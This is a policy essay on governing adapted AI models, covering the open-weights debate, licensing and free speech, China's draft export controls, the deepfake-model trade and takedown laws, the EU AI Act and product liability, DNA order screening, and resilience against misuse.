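The dispute over publishing weights became much more intense in July 2026, after Kimi K3 came close to the leading US models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter, makes the case for open models and against restricting them.

The letter's signatories argue that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own or paying a leading developer's prices. More companies can then compete, which lowers costs. Customers can keep control of their data and avoid depending on a single supplier. The signatories also think openness improves security, because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need comparable models. Outside researchers can examine an open model for flaws that might go unseen in a closed one. The signatories concede that developers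 lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace.

Anthropic didn't sign. In a statement on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said the company had never advocated banning open weights. He argued that banning US businesses from using them would do nothing about criminals. Anthropic wants governments to require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei accepts that the tests would have to be global to work, which would require China's agreement.

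His main disagreement with the letter is over defence. He thinks a capable model might let attackers use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while preparing a defence would take years. He favours testing whether openness helps defenders more than attackers.

Both sides have money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that a company's business model helps predict its position. Nvidia founded an alliance to promote open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", and it sells the chips they run on. Anthropic sells access to closed models. But OpenAI and Google also sell closed models, and both signed the letter.

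Research needs are a strong argument for publishing weights. *Deep Ignorance* depended on researchers being able to alter models freely, and it released its own models so that others could study the same defences. The argument that published weights give users independence also grew stronger in June, when a government order led Anthropic to cut off every user of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The defence argument is weaker as a reason to publish weights immediately, since Mozilla's use of Mythos Preview shows that defenders can benefit from a capable model that attackers can't download. In biology, publishing early could do more harm. The best case for openness therefore covers most models but not necessarily the most dangerous ones, and the two sides disagree less about this than their public debate suggests.

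### Would licensing violate the First Amendment?

A US law that made developers get permission before publishing weights would raise a free speech problem under the First Amendment. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require government approval before someone publishes.

In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) argues that Americans have a right to receive what AI models produce, and that developers make protected editorial choices when they select training data, set a model's aims and design its safeguards. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) similarly argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models.

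These arguments are easier to apply to a model's answers than to its weights. People can read an answer, but weights are billions of numbers whose main purpose is to make a computer do something. A court could treat publishing them as speech, as conduct or as a mixture of both. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but still recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system.

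*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) suggests what such protections might look like. In that case, the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly and to go to court themselves if they wanted to stop a film. A licensing system for weights could likewise have published criteria and a short deadline, and require the government to show a judge why a particular model was too dangerous to publish. This would be easier to show with test results for an altered version of that model than with a compute total alone.

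The question may stay theoretical for now. According to Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026), a recent executive order by President Trump explicitly rejected mandatory licensing for the publication or release of new models. Many of the most widely used open models also come from developers in China, over whom US law has limited influence.

### China's proposed controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. A company would need a licence to export the weights or other core technology of a large model that met any one of three tests. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists the tests as at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute, at least 2 trillion weights, and a place in the global top ten on measures such as performance or use.

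The compute test alone would have covered no Chinese model released as of 20 October, because the largest training run had used an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Four models had at least 2 trillion weights, including Kimi K3. Many Chinese developers build models that use only a small part of their weights for each token, which keeps training compute low for the model's size. The size test therefore covers models that the compute test misses, though a developer could avoid it by keeping a model just under 2 trillion weights. The top-ten test is harder to predict, because rankings disagree and a model could qualify on a single narrow measure.

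China's commerce ministry says its draft export curbs are meant to keep AI under human control and prevent attacks on critical infrastructure. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) also quotes a consultant who sees the plan as a sign that Beijing will use its growing advantage in these industries. Both motives are plausible, since the draft would ban exports of certain AI tools for attacking sensitive systems but also covers chip designs and solar technology.

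The effect of China's proposed export controls on open weights is uncertain. The controls don't cover technology that is already public, and the government has promised simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, adds that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs. The plan thus differs from the US order of June, which restricted access to hosted models, and from the dormant US control on weights, which exempts published weights. China's government could intervene before a company published a new leading model, but it couldn't recall Kimi K3 or control what foreigners make from it.

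The consultation ended on 15 November, and the controls were still a proposal in early December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). A temporary duty to register exports of the listed technologies took effect at once. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) explains that such exports include licensing a model's weights to someone abroad. It is less clear whether posting weights for anyone to download also counts, and Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes the scope of the duty as unsettled.

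For now, the exemption for public technology may even speed up publication. ChinaTalk points out that companies have a reason to release their largest models before the rules become final.

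## Which controls work after a model has been adapted?

Controls on hosting, use and physical materials, along with defensive measures, can still work after someone has adapted a model, because they don't depend on who trained it or how much compute that took. They are most effective against common harms that pass through businesses a government can find, and offer much less protection against a single catastrophic attack.

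Ansari found a similar pattern when he assessed 20 ways of governing models while they run. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards inside a model, but controls that a platform applies from outside can survive it. The technology for 15 of the 20 is already in commercial use, but it is reliable only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has limited skill.

### The trade in deepfake models

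Sexual deepfakes are fake intimate images of real people, made without their consent. They are a good test case for these controls because people have made them with cheaply adapted models for years, and researchers have data from before and after several attempts to stop them.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted the models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image generators. There were 34,439, and users had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022. Four-fifths of the models were LoRA adapters. According to online tutorials and the models' own descriptions, a user could make one from as few as 20 photographs, in as little as 15 minutes, on a computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. Renting an H100 for 15 minutes costs less than a dollar. Not all the targets were famous, and one had fewer than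 10,000 Instagram followers.

The researchers then examined 15,349 versions of two open-weight image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. Judging by names and descriptions, they found that about 2,080 were meant to depict a real person, and 96% of those depicted women. Flux came out in August 2024, and by December, 44% of the new Flux adapters they examined on Civitai were meant to depict real people.

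For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues didn't run any of the models, so we can't tell from their figures how many sexual images people made. A single download could lead to none or to thousands. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", but they had a reason to avoid explicit labels because Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people. It still allowed models of real people as long as the example images on the page weren't sexual.

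The "Celebrity" models also came from only 2,804 accounts, one of which had posted 975. A host that wanted to remove most of these models could start with a fairly small number of uploaders.

### Who can interrupt the trade?

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) maps eleven kinds of technology that contribute to this abuse and sorts them into five roles. Different businesses can act at each role.

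| Role | Who can act | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | owners of datasets, models and apps | cities have sued apps that "undress" people in photographs |
| Distribution | social networks and other websites | US law requires many of them to remove reported images |
| Discovery | search engines, app stores, advertisers, forums | Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in 2018 |
| Infrastructure | model-sharing sites and web hosts | a large deepfake site closed in 2025 after losing a service provider |
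| Payment | card and payment companies | Civitai lost its card processor in 2025 |

The same map covers closed models. In December 2025, people used xAI's Grok on the social network X to make thousands of sexualised images of women and girls. Because xAI ran the model, it could step in directly, which it couldn't do with an adapter on someone's own computer.

Civitai's own rules had limited effect while it enforced them loosely. The site let users offer small payments for custom images and models. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, analysed 4,847 of these requests from October 2023 to January 2025 and found 323 for depictions of real people, 289 of them for women. Civitai prohibited such requests in August 2024, but people kept posting them. It also displayed a warning that only non-sexual images of real people were allowed,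 but the warning was missing from ten of the 24 deepfake requests that involved explicit content.

Payment companies got a faster response. In May 2025, Civitai's card processor cut it off, so users could no longer buy the site's currency or start new memberships (404 Media, *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*). That month the site banned all models designed to reproduce real people, citing both payment pressure and new laws (404 Media, *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*). Another site, Tensor.Art, restricted celebrity and pornographic models under similar pressure (404 Media, *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*).

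Pressure from payment companies is a blunt control. These companies act in their own business interests, and Tensor.Art's restrictions covered pornographic models whether or not they depicted a real person. The pressure also depends on the site wanting card payments, which a volunteer archive may not.

### Did the models disappear?

Hawkins and colleagues expected Civitai to remove every model in their study, according to an update to their press release, *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025). But Civitai gave uploaders notice, and its users organised to save the models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that they put more than 5,000 on Hugging Face. That is about one for every seven "Celebrity" models Hawkins and colleagues had counted, not including copies on smaller sites and private computers.

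In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight model-sharing sites for image models advertised for purposes that the sites prohibit or restrict. By May 2026 they had found 23,947. One archive site listed 8,318 of these, including 997 that Civitai had removed but anyone could still download. Most of the models produced sexual images of fictional or generic people, or copied protected characters, so the 997 aren't a count of deepfake models still available.

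Wang and colleagues identified only 935 models of real people across all eight sites, compared with 34,439 on Civitai alone before the ban. The methods were too different to treat this as a 97% fall. Hawkins and colleagues counted the Civitai models using a tag that covered nearly everything of this kind on the site, while Wang and colleagues searched with a short list of keywords and kept only the models whose descriptions clearly advertised a prohibited use. The low number still suggests that openly labelled deepfake models have become harder to find. That makes much more difference to a teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate than to someone who already has the file or can train a new adapter in 15 minutes.

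The archive is vulnerable, though, because it stores many of its files on Hugging Face, where Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of them to just 424 accounts. Most of the folders had an empty description or none, which made them hard for moderators to notice. If sites shared digital fingerprints of the files they had banned, Hugging Face could find exact copies automatically. An uploader could avoid detection by changing a few numbers in the file, but most people reposting thousands of models probably wouldn't bother unless the sites began checking.

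### Takedown laws

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025 (Rosenfeld and Myers, *2025 Take It Down Act*, 2025). The Act made it a federal crime to knowingly post, or threaten to post, intimate images of someone without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. The maximum sentence is two years in prison when the victim is an adult and three when the victim is a minor (McCarter, *Abusive Images Are Posted on an Online Platform Now What*).

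The Act also gave websites and apps that mainly host users' content until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process (Skadden, *‘Take It Down Act’ Requires Online Platforms To Remove Unauthorized Intimate Images*, 2025). Fanvue, one such platform, complies by removing an image within 48 hours of a valid request and taking reasonable steps to find near-identical copies and stop people from uploading it again (Fanvue, *Non-consensual Intimate Image Takedown*, 2026).

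The best study of the Act's effect so far covers only its announcement. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 28 April 2025, and within a week MrDeepfakes, one of the largest deepfake sites, shut down. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, measured what happened next on three other sites. They needed an estimate of how much deepfake activity there would have been anyway, so they built one from each site's other pornographic sections:

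Ŷ(t) = w₁X₁(t) + w₂X₂(t) + …

X₁, X₂, … are the weekly numbers of posts in the other sections. The weights w make Ŷ follow the real deepfake activity Y as closely as possible before the event. After the event, Y − Ŷ is the estimated effect. If the law and the closure had discouraged people, this effect would have been negative.

The effect wasn't negative on any of the three sites. Posts and requests rose above the estimate and stayed there, and some sites gained new contributors. Something similar happened in 2018, when many members of the deepfakes forum that Reddit banned moved to MrDeepfakes.

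The result is good evidence that closing one site didn't end the activity, but weaker evidence that the closure caused the increase. On one site, posting had started to rise before either event. Image generators were also improving quickly in 2025, which would have increased posts in the deepfake sections but not necessarily in the others. The study doesn't compare the increase with the activity lost when MrDeepfakes closed, so total activity may have risen or fallen. Its data end in September 2025, eight months before the removal requirement for platforms took effect.

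The removal duty covers images and videos, but a LoRA adapter is a file of numbers, so a woman who finds a model of herself online probably can't use the Act to have it removed. State laws may help, but Ding and colleagues reviewed 63 of them and found that several criminalise "creating" such images without making clear who counts as the creator. The creator could be the person who typed the request, the person who trained the adapter or the company that built the app.

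The EU has gone further by adding a ban to the AI Act in its 2026 amendments. The ban covers AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material and applies from 2 December 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Because the Act regulates AI systems and those who supply and use them, the ban can apply to an "undressing" app before a victim has found any images. It is too new for anyone to have measured its effect, and it will be hard to enforce against an app run anonymously from outside the EU.

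### Rules that follow the use

The AI Act also imposes duties that don't depend on compute. A system counts as high-risk if its intended use is on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and border control, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as machinery or medical devices. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, keep records, make human oversight possible and show that the system complies before selling it. A business that uses the system, called a deployer, has lighter duties. It must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and keep the logs.

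Suppose a recruitment firm spends $20 fine-tuning a downloaded model to rank job applicants. This is far too little fine-tuning to make the firm the provider of the underlying model under the one-third rule. But the firm has built a hiring system and put it into service under its own name, so it is the provider of that system and has the full set of duties. The same is true if it sets up a general chatbot to rank applicants without fine-tuning, because it has given the chatbot a new, high-risk purpose. If it buys a finished ranking tool and uses it as intended, the seller is the provider and the firm is only a deployer.

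Regulating high-risk uses closes a gap that compute thresholds leave open, because the duties fall on whoever decided to use a model for something important. It works on employers and banks because regulators can find them and they have customers and reputations to protect. It would do little about the misuse that worries people most. Criminals won't register their phishing systems, and the Act's list of high-risk uses includes neither cyberattacks nor pathogen design. The Act also exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, which probably covers many of the biological models discussed earlier.

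The 2026 amendments postponed these duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for listed uses such as the recruitment firm's, and by a year, to 2 August 2028, for regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are mostly exempt until somebody significantly changes their design, so a longer delay exempts more systems.

### Who pays for the harm?

Liability can apply sooner, because a court doesn't need a list of risky uses. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products sold after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control takes on the maker's liability. If a clinic-software firm fine-tunes an open model and the result gives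 dangerous dosing advice, the firm can't escape liability simply by blaming the model's developer.

The directive exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which protects volunteers and university groups that publish adapted models. A patient harmed by an adapted model may therefore have a claim against a company that sells it, but not against the hobbyist who published it.

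The threat of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to test adapted models before selling them, without a regulator having to find each model. But the threat is weak when the defendant can't be identified or can't pay. Someone who fine-tunes a model for fraud will hide, and a small firm can't pay for a disaster that costs billions. Victims may also struggle to show which change caused the harm when one company built the base model, a second fine-tuned it and a third wrote the prompts.

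### Screening DNA orders

A biological design is harmless until someone makes it, which often starts with ordering DNA. Many of the largest suppliers already screen orders. Their software compares each sequence with the genes of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and staff check whether the customer has a legitimate reason for a suspicious order. The same checks apply whether the design came from a leading closed model, a fine-tuned open model or a textbook.

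Under a 2024 US framework, federally funded laboratories were to buy only from suppliers that screened. President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025. The November 2026 policy described earlier places duties on suppliers and customers. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed mandatory screening as part of its Biotech Act. Screening is voluntary in most other countries, so a buyer refused by one company can try another.

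Screening can also fail at companies that do it. Kevin Esvelt's research group at MIT reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had sent it disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Attackers can split a sequence among several suppliers, each of which sees only a harmless-looking piece, or make short stretches of DNA on their own benchtop machine. They don't need synthesis at all if they can get a natural sample.

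Screening doesn't depend on how a model was made, but it has to keep up with what better models can design. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used freely available AI tools to redesign dangerous proteins. The new versions had different sequences but might have worked in the same way, and screening software missed many of them. After the researchers and suppliers updated the software, it caught most, but not all, of the versions likely to work.

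Even with these gaps, DNA screening is unusually valuable because it happens before any harm is done and involves only a small number of companies. Closing the gaps would mostly mean requiring every DNA supplier and every maker of benchtop synthesis machines to screen, and letting them compare suspicious orders, neither of which depends on knowing which models exist.

### Making attacks do less damage

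Bernardi and colleagues divide society's adaptation to AI into measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. For a scam that imitates a chief executive's voice, a criminal penalty might deter some attempts, a rule that staff must call back before sending money would defend against the rest, and insurance would cover some of the losses. The call-back rule and the insurance work even if nobody learns which model produced the voice.

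In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that resilience should take priority over keeping powerful AI out of the wrong hands. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used for marketing or phishing, so they would put most of the defence in email filters, browsers and staff training. They also argue that restricting AI to a few companies makes society more fragile, because so much then depends on those companies. The June order that cut defenders off from Mythos 5 is an example of this fragility.

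Cybersecurity in 2026 is the best test so far of the argument for resilience, and the results are mixed. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to repair Firefox quickly, as advocates of resilience would predict, but the fixes still have to reach users before attackers exploit the flaws.

Suppose half of the computers still at risk install a fix each week, so the share still exposed after t weeks is 0.5^t. If attackers need four weeks to build a working attack, about 6% of computers are still exposed when they finish. If they need three days, 74% are. Faster attack development therefore undoes much of the benefit of finding the bug, unless updates speed up too. Browser makers can install updates automatically, but a hospital with old equipment may have to test each one first.

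Mozilla had the model before attackers did, so its success supports combining resilience with access controls. It is weak evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger view that resilience should come first.

### Are these controls too late for a catastrophe?

Many of these controls act only after someone has been hurt. A site removes an image after the victim finds it, and a court awards damages after an injury. Criminal law can deter people beforehand, but only if they expect to be caught. Someone who fine-tunes a model at home leaves no record with a cloud provider or developer, and may live in a country that won't cooperate. Ansari found no mechanism adequate against a highly capable state running its own models.

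Partial protection is still worth having against fraud, but it may not be enough against an engineered pandemic. If controls stop each attempt with probability s, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − s^n.

If controls stop each attempt with probability s = 0.9, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 88%. Punishing those responsible afterwards would not save the victims, which strengthens Barnett's case for preventing dangerous models in the first place.

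Supporters of downstream controls can answer that an attack has to get past more than one of them. A biological attacker needs a workable design, the DNA, laboratory skill and a way to spread the result, and must then overcome any existing vaccines and disease monitoring. If three independent obstacles each stop 90% of attempts, only one attempt in 1,000 gets past them all, and the chance of a success in 20 attempts falls to 2%. The obstacles aren't fully independent, because a skilled and well-funded group is more likely to beat all three. But adding a second or third obstacle still helps far more than slightly improving the first.

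They can also point out that upstream controls no longer work on any model whose weights are public, which leaves little besides downstream controls. This is a strong reason to build DNA screening and faster software updates now, whatever happens to compute thresholds. But it doesn't justify publishing a model that could help someone cause a pandemic, because screening would then have to stop every buyer who tried to order dangerous DNA, despite the gaps described above.
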